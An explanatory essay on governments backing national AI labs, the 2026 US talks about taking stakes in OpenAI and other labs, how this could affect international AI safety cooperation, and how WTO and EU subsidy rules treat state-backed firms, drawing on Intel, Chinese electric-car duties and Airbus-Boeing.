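# State-backed national AI champions, market fragmentation and international safety cooperation

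## What it means for a government to back an AI lab

A state-backed champion is a company that its government openly supports with money, ownership, guaranteed purchases or political promotion so that it can beat foreign rivals. Governments have supported aircraft makers, steelworks and telephone companies this way for generations, and in about 2025 they began to do the same for AI companies. Chinese state funds hold shares in companies that train large AI models. Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia have set up their own AI developers, and France's public investment bank owns shares in Mistral, the best-known European developer. In the United States, President Donald Trump and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman discussed in 2026 whether the government should own part of the industry.

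The most capable AI systems pose risks that cross borders, such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Several governments now test these systems and share some of their findings with one another. Open state backing could undo part of that cooperation if other countries responded by excluding the backed companies, writing separate rules and keeping their findings to themselves.

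### Frontier labs, champions and the forms of backing

A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains some of the world's most capable AI models. Few organizations qualify. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead in the United States, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu are some months behind. A state-owned developer with middling models is not a frontier lab, however much its government spends. Mistral and the Gulf developers are borderline cases or fall short, but they matter here because their governments have gone further in backing them than the US government has with its own labs.

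Calling a lab a "champion" implies that the government supports it to keep it ahead of foreign competitors. A ministry that buys chatbot licences is a customer, and it becomes a backer when it buys them for that purpose. Outsiders can rarely observe the purpose directly, so they infer it from the form of support. The table lists these forms from lightest to heaviest.

| Form of backing | What the government gives | What influence it gains |
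| --- | --- | --- |
| Political promotion | Public praise, diplomatic help with foreign sales | Favour that it can withdraw |
| Public contracts | Revenue and a prestigious customer | Terms of use, and the threat of cancelling |
| Cheap computing power, land or energy | Lower costs and faster construction | A say over where the lab builds and whose chips it uses |
| Grants and loan guarantees | Cash, or cheaper borrowing because the state would bear a default | Conditions on spending, and rights to claw money back |
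| Minority shares | Capital, and a sign that the state wants the firm to succeed | A financial interest in the firm's value, plus votes or a board seat if the terms allow |
| Voting control | Capital, and often protection from takeover | Power to choose directors or decide major questions |
| Full ownership | The whole budget | In principle, every decision |

Promotion costs a government almost nothing. In February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron told French television viewers to download Mistral's assistant, Le Chat, instead of ChatGPT. A month earlier, Trump had hosted the launch of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend $500 billion of private money on American data centres.

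Contracts bring labs more money and tie them more closely to the government. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. These relationships can also break down. Anthropic wanted extra guardrails on military use of its models, the talks failed, and in March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk (China Daily, 2026).

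Outside the United States, governments most often back AI labs by helping with computing, land and power. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $84 million) of vouchers in July 2025 to cut companies' bills for rented computing. The European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres in February 2025, and Mistral had already used time on Leonardo, an EU-funded supercomputer in Italy, for its first model. The US Energy Department also picked four federal sites for private AI data centres in July 2025. More unusually, Abu Dhabi is helping to house an American lab. OpenAI is an early tenant of the campus that the emirate announced in May 2025, which has a planned capacity of five gigawatts.

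Grants and loans usually come with conditions, and the US government has lately taken shares in some of the companies it supports. The Washington Examiner's *Unusual government interventions into the private sector under Trump* (2025) lists a $620 million loan and $50 million of incentives to Vulcan Elements, a magnet maker, in return for stock and warrants (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price). In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the government should "backstop" the company's spending on chips and data centres, as SiliconANGLE recalled in 2026, but she soon retracted the word. A backstop would have been valuable even if the government never paid out, because lenders charge less when a government backs the borrower.

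China has gone furthest in buying shares in AI labs. Beijing created a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) in January 2025, and that March Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, raised more than 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) from state-linked investors in Hangzhou. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, joined Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round in September 2025. Gulf funds also invest abroad. Abu Dhabi's MGX invested in OpenAI in 2024, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic in 2025. State investment does not always amount to state backing, since a small holding by a foreign fund does not make either lab a Gulf champion.

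In the heavier forms of state backing, a government's control over a company can exceed its share of ownership. In 2021 a Chinese state entity bought 1% of a key Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and a large AI developer, and received a seat on its board. The U.S. government has a comparable "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, describes as a right to veto plant closures and certain other decisions. Full state ownership occurs mostly in the Gulf. Abu Dhabi's government runs the Technology Innovation Institute, which trains the Falcon models, and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund launched its own AI company, Humain, in May 2025.

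### Intel as the precedent

The American government's largest recent share purchase was in the chipmaker Intel, which announced in August 2025 that the government would buy 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, $8.9 billion in all, for 9.9% of the company. The purchase needed no new money from Congress, because the government converted money it still owed Intel into shares. This was $5.7 billion in grants under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories, and $3.2 billion under a programme to make secure chips for the military. Patterson and Mallaby (2026), in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, note how odd it is that a Biden-era grant policy paid for a Trump-era policy of buying stakes in companies.

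The terms gave Washington little formal power. It has no board seat or special rights to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. It also gave up the claw-back and profit-sharing clauses attached to $2.2 billion of earlier grants, so in that respect its contractual hold on the company loosened when it became a shareholder. But one clause discourages Intel from giving up majority ownership of its foundry, the business that makes chips for other companies. For five years, the government may buy a further 5% of Intel at $20 a share, but only if Intel's stake in the foundry falls below 51%. That would give the government cheap stock at the other owners' expense.

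Intel also warned investors that having the government as a large shareholder could expose it to "foreign subsidy laws" or other restrictions abroad, according to a company filing quoted by PYMNTS. In 2024, 76% of Intel's revenue came from outside the United States, including 29% from China, according to The Standard's *Intel warns US stake could hurt international sales, future grants*. A risk disclosure is weak evidence that anything will happen, since lawyers list even unlikely hazards in such documents. Still, it shows that a company in this position took the first step of the argument, that state backing can lead other countries to impose restrictions, seriously enough to disclose it.

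The government's bet on Intel went well financially. Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% by July 2026, in a broad rally for chip stocks, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Washington also took stakes in other companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington's Growing Portfolio* counted thirty announced deals worth $26.7 billion since January 2025. *When Washington Takes a Stake*, from the investment bank Jefferies, later counted 37 worth roughly $27.6 billion, with chips and critical minerals making up over 80% of the value. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) describes nine of these deals, all in quantum computing and announced by the Commerce Department in a single week, as closer to term sheets than to signed agreements.

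### The 2026 talks about owning part of the AI labs

Altman first proposed government stakes in AI companies to Trump in 2025, according to a report by the news outlet NOTUS that Reuters relayed on June 5, 2026 (*US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports*). In the version then under discussion, the labs would voluntarily give the government shares, and the returns would go to public purposes, perhaps a dividend for every household. Trump confirmed the talks on June 5, describing an arrangement "where the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies" (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). Later in June he was still promoting the plan, saying it would make Americans rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*).

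Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much heavier proposal from the left, a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. The tax would put nearly $7 trillion into a public fund, as Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*. An independent commission would run the fund and could block company decisions that it judged harmful to the public. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, gives the expected payout from a first dividend of 5% as $1,000 per person, which is about what $350 billion comes to across the US population. Trump remarked that he and Sanders were not that far apart on the economics, but they were very far apart on control, since the administration's talks had centred on gifts of shares and the Sanders bill would give the public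 half of each company and a veto.

The administration had not agreed on a design. According to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes*, in mid-June Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI shares to seed Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the idea. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that the labs are unlikely to pay normal dividends for a very long time, so it is unclear what a household would receive.

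On July 2 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake. Under the plan, as summarized in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*, every leading American lab would contribute the same share to a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays state residents a yearly dividend out of oil wealth. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, a 5% stake was worth about $42.6 billion. The talks were conceptual, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress, because the government had no unpaid grants to the labs that it could convert into shares, as it had with Intel.

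OpenAI's motive is open to argument. Altman says that he wants the public to share the gains from AI. Investors who spoke to Axios thought that it looked more like a publicity stunt or a bid for favour, at a moment when the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. Both could be true. What sets the proposal apart from ordinary backing is the direction of the gift: the lab would give and the government would receive. Washington's contribution would be its implied approval and its new interest in the company's success, neither of which appears on a balance sheet. (Whether trade law would treat such a stake as a subsidy is a separate question.)

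Anthropic's position was less enthusiastic and less explicit. The Standard's *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake* reports that, on the day of the Financial Times story, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters the two sides had not discussed a stake, and that Anthropic declined to comment. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* notes that the denial rests on one unnamed source. Anthropic had publicly endorsed a related idea in its June policy framework, which supported "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", meaning investments that people would own before AI disrupts their jobs, with priority for the workers most exposed. The framework favoured spreading ownership of capital but did not offer the government shares in Anthropic.

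The US government does not appear to have completed a deal for a stake in a frontier lab by the start of December 2026. Neither of the two tallies of federal deals lists one, and neither OpenAI nor the government has announced one. The tallies are imperfect because agencies report their holdings differently, but a multibillion-dollar share transfer by a company preparing to go public would be hard to hide. The government's existing stakes in other companies are a precedent for the proposal, but the politics had become less favorable. Fortune (2026) reported that by late August market strategists expected those stakes to face scrutiny in Congress and the courts around the midterm elections.

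### From backing to foreign suspicion

The claim under examination is a chain with three links. A government openly backs a lab. Other governments then come to regard the lab as an instrument of that government, one that might undercut competitors with public money, pass on their citizens' data or cut off their access on orders from its capital. Acting on that suspicion, they do some or all of the following:

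- **Exclusion:** they keep the lab's models out of their markets or their public purchasing.
- **Divergent standards:** they write their own technical tests and legal requirements, either because they distrust rules that the lab's home government helped to shape or because they want rules that suit their own companies.
- **Less sharing:** they pass on fewer results of model tests and fewer incident reports, which are notices to an authority that an AI system caused or nearly caused serious harm.

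Government backing for an AI lab does not necessarily fragment the market or end safety cooperation. Foreign officials may not mind the backing, just as most don't mind farm subsidies. They may become suspicious but keep buying from the lab because nothing else is as good. A country could also bar the lab from its ministries while its own scientists kept comparing test results with the lab's home government.

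The last outcome depends mainly on AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before release. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and several institutes work together in an international network. State backing could damage this work even if foreign governments weren't already suspicious. If the American government owned 5% of OpenAI, a CAISI finding that delayed an OpenAI release would cost the Treasury money. Axios made this point about domestic policy, saying the government would have a vested interest in decisions on limiting a model's release. A British official reading an American test report that found no problems would have the same concern.

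### Telling the effect of backing from the effect of rivalry

The claim is hard to test mainly because rivalry between states can produce everything it describes. A government that fears falling behind a rival has reason to fund its own labs heavily, ban the rival's models, set its own standards and keep its test results secret. Backing and fragmentation would then rise together across countries and years even if neither affected the other, and a simple comparison of high-backing and low-backing cases would show a strong link.

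State backing can also be a response to exclusion abroad, rather than a cause of it. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and in May 2024 China raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for the third phase of its state chip fund. At least some of that backing was a response to the restrictions.

A government may also control a lab that it does not back. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, which it lifted around the beginning of July. At the time the US government was in open dispute with Anthropic. Foreign customers who lost access, or feared losing it, had good reason for suspicion even though the government owned no shares in the company. Similarly, Semafor reported that officials had told CAISI to stop some of its work on reviewing models while they put a new executive order into effect.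 Any effect on cooperation with other institutes would not have come from a government stake in a lab.

The most direct way to separate the effect of state backing from that of rivalry is to compare how foreign governments treat firms from the same country. Rivalry with China is the same whether a Chinese company is private or state-owned, so if foreign governments restrict both alike, backing explains little, and if they restrict the state-owned firm more, it explains more. Friendly countries can also be compared. France and Germany are not security rivals, so if Germany resisted Mistral because a French state bank owns part of it, that would be hard to attribute to rivalry. It also helps to look at cases where backing changes on a known date and relations between the countries do not. Intel comes close, as a single company with published terms and most of its sales abroad, although tariffs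 and chip controls were changing in the same months.

The official reasons for restricting a firm are also useful but limited evidence. Subsidy laws require proof that a government helped the firm, while security laws usually require only a risk, so a state that uses a subsidy law is at least claiming to object to the backing. But officials choose whichever law is easiest to use. It would be better evidence if the restrictions lapsed after the government sold its shares, because that would indicate that the shareholding was a reason for them.

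The cleanest test of how state ownership affects an AI lab's treatment abroad would be a US government stake in one lab and not in another. If the government owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, rivalry between Washington and other countries would affect both labs, so any difference in how foreign regulators, buyers and safety institutes treated them would be evidence of the stake's effect. Altman's proposal that every leading lab give up the same 5% would rule out this comparison. Without it, most of the evidence has to come from other industries, where governments have spent decades deciding how to treat foreign state-backed firms.

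## Tariffs, subsidy rules and retaliation against state-financed firms

Governments have argued about foreign state money longest in trade law. Since 1995 the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 166 members trade under common rules, has had a legal definition of a subsidy and a procedure for responding to one. The definition is narrower than the everyday meaning, so a government can own part of a company, praise it abroad and send diplomats to sell its products without legally subsidizing it.

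### How trade law identifies a subsidy

Under the WTO's subsidies agreement, other countries can act against government support only if it passes three tests.

To count as a subsidy, support must be a financial contribution by a government or a public body. Article 1, in the WTO's *Multilateral Agreements On Trade In Goods*, lists grants, loans, injections of share capital, loan guarantees and taxes that a government chooses not to collect. It also lists goods and services that the state provides, and the state's purchases of goods. The list does not include promotion, so Macron's endorsement of Le Chat on television was not a subsidy to Mistral. It also omits purchases of services, so a ministry that overpays for servers makes a financial contribution, but one that overpays for chatbot subscriptions may not. A WTO panel once treated that omission as deliberate, but the appeal judges set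 its reading aside without settling the point.

The contribution must also confer a benefit. ASEAN's *Subsidies (excluding export subsidies)* describes this as leaving the recipient "better off", and the comparison is with market terms. Share capital from the state confers a benefit if private investors in that country would not normally have invested on the same terms. A loan confers a benefit if the company pays less interest than it would on a comparable commercial loan, and a guarantee does if it makes borrowing cheaper for the company after counting the guarantee fee.

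Finally, the subsidy must be specific, meaning the government reserves it for certain companies or industries. A guarantee for one AI lab is specific, unlike a tax cut for every business. The agreement prohibits subsidies that depend on exporting or using domestic goods, and always treats them as specific.

An importing country can respond to such a subsidy with a countervailing duty, a tariff that offsets the subsidy's effect. Its trade authority must first investigate, normally at the request of domestic producers who together make at least a quarter of the country's output of the product. In special circumstances the authority can start an investigation itself. It must show how large the subsidy is, and that the subsidized imports are causing or threatening material injury to the domestic industry, or holding back the creation of a new one. The duty may not exceed the subsidy, and it lapses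 after five years unless a review finds that it is still necessary.

A government can also complain to the WTO, which is the better route when its firms have lost export sales. If the subsidizing government loses the case and does not comply, WTO arbitrators set the yearly value of its goods on which the complainant may put tariffs, whether or not those goods are related to the case. This route has become less reliable because the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing government can often stall a case by appealing. The EU and China belong to a substitute appeal arrangement, but the United States does not.

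### Why a model sold online falls outside these rules

These measures apply to goods. The WTO's *The Scope of the SCM Agreement* describes the subsidy rules as relevant for trade in goods. Customs officers can charge a duty on a subsidized car at the border, but a designer in Lyon who pays to use a model running in Texas is importing a service.

The General Agreement on Trade in Services sets no specific limits on subsidies and provides for no countervailing duties. Its Article XV, quoted in *Subsidies in the GATS* (Honeck 2006), commits members to negotiate subsidy rules and to consider "the appropriateness of countervailing procedures". Those negotiations began in 1995 and have produced no binding rules. The treaty does bar members from treating one foreign supplier worse than another. In sectors they have agreed to open, members must also treat foreign suppliers like their own, which can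 limit subsidies reserved for domestic firms. But these duties protect foreign suppliers selling in the subsidizing country. A country harmed by subsidized services from abroad can request consultations, and the other side owes the request only "sympathetic consideration".

Countervailing duties apply only to goods, so if Washington guaranteed an American lab's loans and the lab then undercut Mistral in France, the EU could not charge a duty on the lab's subscriptions. Chips, servers and cars with a model inside are goods, which makes Intel much more exposed to the older subsidy rules than OpenAI. The grants Intel received were clearly financial contributions under those rules. But when Washington converted the rest of the money into shares, it paid about 17% less than the stock's closing price on the day of the announcement, so Intel gave up valuable shares in return and kept a smaller benefit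 than grants would have left it.

### The EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation

The EU already controlled subsidies from its member states but had no equivalent check on money that companies received from non-EU governments, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR) closed this gap for the EU market when it began to apply in July 2023. It covers every sector, including services. According to Arnold & Porter's *New EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation Now Live* (2023), it lets the Commission review and remedy the effects of foreign subsidies inside the EU. It does not prohibit the subsidies themselves.

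The EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation defines a subsidy by the same three elements as the WTO, but with a longer list of financial contributions. The list includes purchases of services, so a Pentagon contract for AI counts as a contribution even if the Pentagon pays a fair price. Companies have to add up all their contributions, including those that aren't subsidies, to determine whether they must notify the Commission of a deal.

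Notification is compulsory in two situations:

- **Mergers and takeovers.** The target, one of the merging companies or the joint venture must be established in the EU with a turnover there of at least €500 million, and the parties together must have received more than €50 million from non-EU governments in the previous three years.
- **Public tenders.** The contract must be worth at least €250 million, and the bidder, with its main subcontractors and suppliers, must have received at least €4 million from a single non-EU country in three years. Where the buyer splits the contract into lots, the bidder's lots must also come to at least €125 million. Bidders below the €4 million line file a declaration instead.

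The deal or award cannot go ahead while the Commission reviews it. The Commission can also call in smaller deals for review before they close, and it can investigate any other business activity on its own initiative. That last power is the most likely to matter for AI labs, because releasing a chatbot in Europe requires no notification under the FSR, few software contracts approach €250 million, and the promising European start-ups a lab might buy usually have far less than €500 million in sales.

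Once it has found a subsidy, the Commission asks whether the money is liable to improve the company's competitive position in the EU and, in doing so, actually or potentially harm competition. Subsidies of up to €4 million over three years are unlikely to do this. The most likely to do so are unlimited state guarantees, money that directly pays for a takeover, rescues of failing companies without a restructuring plan, and support that lets a bidder submit an unduly cheap tender. The Commission may then weigh the harm against any benefits of the subsidy, such as developing an activity that Europe needs, although its 2026 report acknowledges that nobody had yet seen an example of this balancing.

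If the harm outweighs the benefits, the Commission can accept commitments from the company or impose remedies. It can make the company repay the subsidy with interest, license its technology on fair terms, sell assets, publish research results or reduce its presence in the market. It can also block a takeover or the award of a contract. A company risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover if it closes a notifiable deal without permission or breaks its commitments, and up to 1% if it supplies misleading information.

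### What the Commission has done with its powers

By July 2026 the Commission had received about 272 merger notifications and 5,150 submissions from bidders in 863 public tenders, according to Sidley's *EU Law Update* (2026). Only a handful led to in-depth investigations, so for most state-backed companies the law has meant filing paperwork.

In the first tender cases, the bidders withdrew before the Commission could rule, so they were in effect excluded without a finding that subsidies had distorted competition. CRRC, a Chinese state-owned train maker, withdrew from a €610 million Bulgarian rail contract in March 2024, a few weeks after the Commission opened an investigation. Two groups with Chinese members dropped out of a Romanian solar project that May.

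The merger cases ended in conditional approval, and two of them involved buyers from the United Arab Emirates, which is not a security rival of the EU. In September 2024 the Commission let e&, a state-controlled Emirati telecoms group, buy most of PPF Telecom, which runs networks in central and south-eastern Europe. The Commission found that e& had an unlimited state guarantee because it was exempt from the country's ordinary bankruptcy law. It concluded that the subsidies had not distorted the purchase, since e& had enough money of its own and no rival bidders, but would have distorted competition afterwards. The company agreed to give up the exemption and to stop most state money from reaching PPF's business in the EU. In November 2025 the Abu Dhabi oil company ADNOC gave up a similar guarantee to buy the German chemicals maker Covestro, which also agreed to share some of its patents.

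On November 3, 2026, the European Commission approved the Chinese online retailer JD.com's takeover of Ceconomy, the German owner of the MediaMarkt and Saturn electronics shops. This is the decision closest to the situation of an AI lab. The Brussels Times' *EU clears JD.com’s takeover of German chain, flags subsidies as market risk* (2026) reports that the Commission found that Chinese loans, tax breaks and grants had helped to build JD.com's logistics and technology, which Ceconomy would then use in Europe. The same reasoning could apply to a lab that trained its models in a subsidized data centre abroad and sold access in Europe. For ten years, JD.com must offer those services to rival retailers on the terms that Ceconomy gets and deal with Ceconomy at market prices, and an independent trustee will monitor compliance. The equivalent for a lab might be a promise to offer its models to everyone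 on equal terms, which would be much less restrictive than a ban.

By July 2026 the Commission had also opened two in-depth investigations on its own initiative. It inspected the offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, in April 2024 and opened an in-depth investigation into the company in December 2025. It opened the other, into the wind-turbine maker Goldwind, in February 2026. The companies have challenged the inspection and a request for information in court, and the EU courts refused to suspend Nuctech's inspection. These cases are slow. Nuctech has been under scrutiny for more than two years, during which developers have released several generations of AI models.

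### Three deals between a lab and its government

The 2026 talks about a US government stake in the AI labs did not settle how trade law would treat such a stake. Its treatment depends on who pays whom and at what price. The table compares the gift of a 5% stake that OpenAI discussed with two other deals.

| Deal | WTO subsidies agreement | Foreign Subsidies Regulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lab gives its government 5% of its shares | No financial contribution, so no subsidy | Nothing to count or notify |
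| The government buys 5% in new shares at the market price | A financial contribution without a benefit, so no subsidy | Counts towards the notification thresholds, but is no subsidy |
| The government guarantees a data-centre loan, which cuts the interest below the market rate | A subsidy, but a duty can reach only exported goods | A subsidy that counts towards the thresholds and that the Commission can investigate |

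A lab's gift of shares to the government is not a subsidy under WTO rules because the government makes no financial contribution. The lab may well expect something back, such as quicker permission to release its models, but such permission does not count as a financial contribution. In 2001 a WTO panel found that export restraints were not a financial contribution either, although they can help domestic manufacturers by keeping raw materials at home and lowering their price. Regulatory favour to a lab would be still harder to fit into the definition. If the government later gave the lab a tax break or an overpriced contract, other countries could challenge that measure separately.

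Lenders might also charge the lab less because they assumed that Washington would not let a company it partly owned go bankrupt. That advantage could be large but difficult to prove. In the e& case, the Commission could point to a provision of Emirati law. An American lab with a 5% government stake would still be under ordinary bankruptcy law, so a regulator's only evidence would be the lenders' assumptions.

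Whether a government's purchase of shares in a lab confers a benefit depends on the terms. If private funds bought the same shares at the same time on the same terms, the government would have behaved like any other investor. If it bought when no one else would, or paid more than private investors would, the difference from market terms would be a benefit. Money paid for existing shares would go to the shareholders who sold them, not to the lab. Buying new shares would count as a contribution in any later takeover or tender, but this might change little, because a lab that had earned even €4 million from US government contracts would already be over the tender threshold.

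The loan guarantee is the clearest subsidy. Suppose a lab borrows $10 billion for a data centre. Lenders would want 8% without the guarantee but accept 5.5% with it, and the government charges the lab a fee of 0.5%. The lab therefore saves 2%, or $200 million a year. OpenAI's finance chief used the word "backstop" for roughly this kind of support, then retracted it. WTO members could not impose countervailing duties in response, because those apply to goods and OpenAI mostly sells services. The European Commission could investigate on its own initiative, but it would need to show that the subsidy improved the lab's position in Europe, and $200 million a year would be modest beside the lab's total spending.

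A donated stake would tie a lab to its government more visibly than any other deal, yet subsidy law covers it least. Foreign officials worried about such a stake would have to act on other grounds.

### The duties on Chinese electric cars

The largest recent subsidy dispute began in October 2023, when the Commission opened an investigation into electric cars made in China without a complaint from industry. Their share of the EU electric car market had grown from about 4% in 2020 to 25%. The Commission found that cheap loans, grants, tax breaks and low-priced batteries threatened to injure European producers. In October 2024, ten member states voted for duties, five voted against and twelve abstained. Germany voted against because its carmakers build and sell many cars in China and feared retaliation.

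The duties took effect at the end of that month and apply for five years, on top of the EU's normal 10% car tariff. According to newmobility.news' *Europe on final straight-line for tariffs on PHEVs made in China* (2026), BYD pays an extra 17%, Geely 18.8% and SAIC, which owns the MG brand, 35.3%. Tesla pays an extra 7.8% on the cars it builds in Shanghai.

These rates help to distinguish tariffs that respond to state backing from tariffs driven by rivalry. Tesla's rate shows that the EU was charging for subsidies received in China, whatever the company's nationality. SAIC, which belongs to the Shanghai government, pays twice as much as BYD, a private company. The difference is better explained by SAIC withholding information, which the Commission replaced with less favourable evidence, than by a penalty for state ownership. By contrast, the United States raised its tariff on Chinese electric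 cars to a flat 100% in 2024, although Chinese brands sold almost none there. It did not base that rate on a calculation of subsidies, and rivalry explains it much better.

China answered with cases against European food and drink. It presented them as ordinary trade investigations, but their timing suggests retaliation. Beijing opened the pork case five days after the Commission announced provisional car duties in June 2024, and the dairy case a day after the Commission published revised rates that August. The brandy case, which hurt France, the main supporter of the duties, had begun in January.

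| Chinese case | Provisional rates | Final rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brandy | 30.6% to 39% (October 2024) | 27.7% to 34.9% (July 2025) |
| Pork | 15.6% to 62.4% (September 2025) | 4.9% to 19.8% (December 2025) |
| Dairy | 21.9% to 42.7% (December 2025) | 7.4% to 11.7% (February 2026) |

China softened all of these measures. It also exempted 34 brandy producers, including the largest cognac houses, that promised to respect minimum prices. The EU took a similar step in January 2026, when it published guidance for carmakers that wanted to replace the duties with minimum prices. Volkswagen was an early beneficiary, for a car it makes in Anhui.

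Chinese carmakers' exports of battery cars to the EU rose by 12% in 2025 despite the duties, and their exports of hybrids, which the duties did not cover, rose by 155%, according to EVMagz. By June 2026 the Commission had prepared duties on plug-in hybrids as well. The Straits Times' *EU, China bet on talks to avoid trade war* (2026) reported that its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said after talks on June 29 that "the status quo is not an option". An unnamed source had said days earlier that Beijing was ready to take countermeasures, according to the Global Times' *China, EU hold intensive trade talks* (2026). The Chinese state owns the Global Times, so the remark was probably a message to Brussels.

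The EU and China settled on October 9, when China agreed to moderate its hybrid car exports. Šefčovič said this could cut them by more than half over four years compared with projections, according to The Straits Times' *China says can avoid 'escalation' after EU trade talks* (2026). China says that no measure will single out Chinese products and that exports will keep growing from their 2025 level, which *China, EU hybrid auto trade deal secures export growth* (Ma and Tao, 2026) puts at 302,000 cars. These claims are compatible because exports can grow from their 2025 level and still fall well short of projections.

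The settlement replaced the planned subsidy duty with a safeguard, a temporary limit on surging imports that requires no finding of subsidy. The EU's quotas apply to hybrids from every country for up to 200 days from December 1, 2026 (EUbusiness, *Commission imposes provisional import quotas on hybrid cars*, 2026). China has the largest quota of any supplier, at 192,000 cars, equivalent to 350,000 a year (Li, *China clinches top hybrid car export quota under EU's provisional measures*, 2026). That annual rate is 16% more than it sold in 2025. The EU also restricted imports from Japan, South Korea and Britain to avoid appearing to target Chinese subsidies.

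The battery-car duties remain, and the EU and China are still working on minimum prices, with ministers due to meet again in March 2027 (The Brussels Times' *EU-China trade talks grapple with tariffs, rare earths, and export controls* (2026)). Smaller disputes also continue. In November, China opened anti-dumping investigations into European rubber chemicals and a type of filament (Law360's *China Opens Antidumping Probes Of EU, Japanese Materials*), though nothing connects them directly to cars.

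### Airbus and Boeing

The United States and Europe fought over aircraft subsidies for seventeen years while remaining military allies, so the case is a good test of what state backing does without a security rivalry. Britain, France, Germany and Spain had lent Airbus money to develop new aircraft, with repayment tied to sales. A 1992 agreement capped such loans at a third of development costs. In October 2004 the United States withdrew from the agreement and complained to the WTO. The EU brought its own complaint about American support for Boeing.

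The United States and the EU each won a WTO case against the other's aircraft subsidies. The WTO found that Airbus had received about $18 billion in loans at below-market interest, the same kind of benefit that a guaranteed data-centre loan would bring. It also found that Boeing had received billions through tax breaks and research contracts from NASA and the Pentagon. Neither side complied fully, and more litigation followed. In October 2019 WTO arbitrators allowed the United States to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year. It charged 10% on aircraft, later 15%, and 25% on products such as wine, cheese and whisky. A year later the arbitrators allowed the EU to put tariffs on $4 billion of American goods a year, and in November 2020 it charged 15% on Boeing aircraft and 25% on a range of farm and industrial goods.

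The tariffs lasted only months after that. The two sides suspended them in March 2021, and in June they extended the suspension for five years. Importers had by then paid more than $3.3 billion. The governments agreed to finance their aircraft makers on market terms and to work together against the "non-market practices" of other countries, which meant above all China and its state-owned aircraft maker, Comac. Here rivalry with a third country reduced retaliation between allies, the opposite of the effect that it has when the subsidizing country is itself the rival. (How the same governments cooperated on air safety during the dispute is a separate matter.)

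### When governments retaliate

In each of these disputes the retaliating government had a domestic industry to defend. The law partly requires this, as a Canadian case shows. In 2017 Boeing asked for duties on the C Series, a small airliner made by Bombardier, after Quebec had put $1 billion into the programme for a 49.5% stake. The US Commerce Department treated the investment as a subsidy and set combined anti-subsidy and anti-dumping duties of 292%. The duties never took effect because in January 2018 the US International Trade Commission, which decides whether an industry has suffered injury, voted 4–0 that Boeing had not. Boeing had no new aircraft of that size to offer the American airline that had ordered the C Series.

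An industry does not have to ask for protection, though, and the car case suggests it may even resist. German carmakers opposed duties meant to help them because they had more to lose in China. An AI developer that depended on American chips or cloud computing might also oppose its own government's proposal to punish a US lab.

Most countries have no lab at or near the frontier, so a subsidized American model is mainly a cheaper product for them, and they have little commercial reason to retaliate. France, China and the Gulf states do have companies to protect. The test under the EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR) is only whether competition in the EU suffers, so the injured rival need not be European. If Washington guaranteed OpenAI's loans and nobody else's, Anthropic or Google might have the strongest case under the regulation. The FSR has no formal complaint procedure, but a Belgian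 football club complained in May 2023 about rivals' alleged Middle Eastern money, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation Start Your Engines* (2023).

Under the FSR, who gives a subsidy matters as well as its size. Liu (2026), in *EU’s approval of JD.com-Ceconomy acquisition shows dialogue works*, complains that the vast majority of the Commission's FSR investigations have targeted Chinese companies. This article is also from the Global Times, but the cases above largely support the complaint. The exceptions are Emirati, and none of the cases concerns an American company, although Washington has awarded tens of billions of dollars in chip grants. The reason may be that Chinese subsidies are larger and more harmful to European industry. But Liu also cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission wants to amend the FSR to reduce friction for "like-minded"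 suppliers, which would make a company's home country matter more openly. Cleary Gottlieb's *The EU’s First FSR Review* (2026) describes the other planned changes, due for adoption in 2027, as higher merger thresholds and simpler forms. An American lab with a government shareholder would probably have less trouble complying with the FSR than a Chinese lab would.

Governments also hold back from retaliating when they need what the other side sells. The October 2026 settlement included a Chinese commitment to keep supplying rare earths, which European factories cannot easily buy elsewhere. The best American models give Washington similar leverage over countries that rely on them, at least until others catch up.

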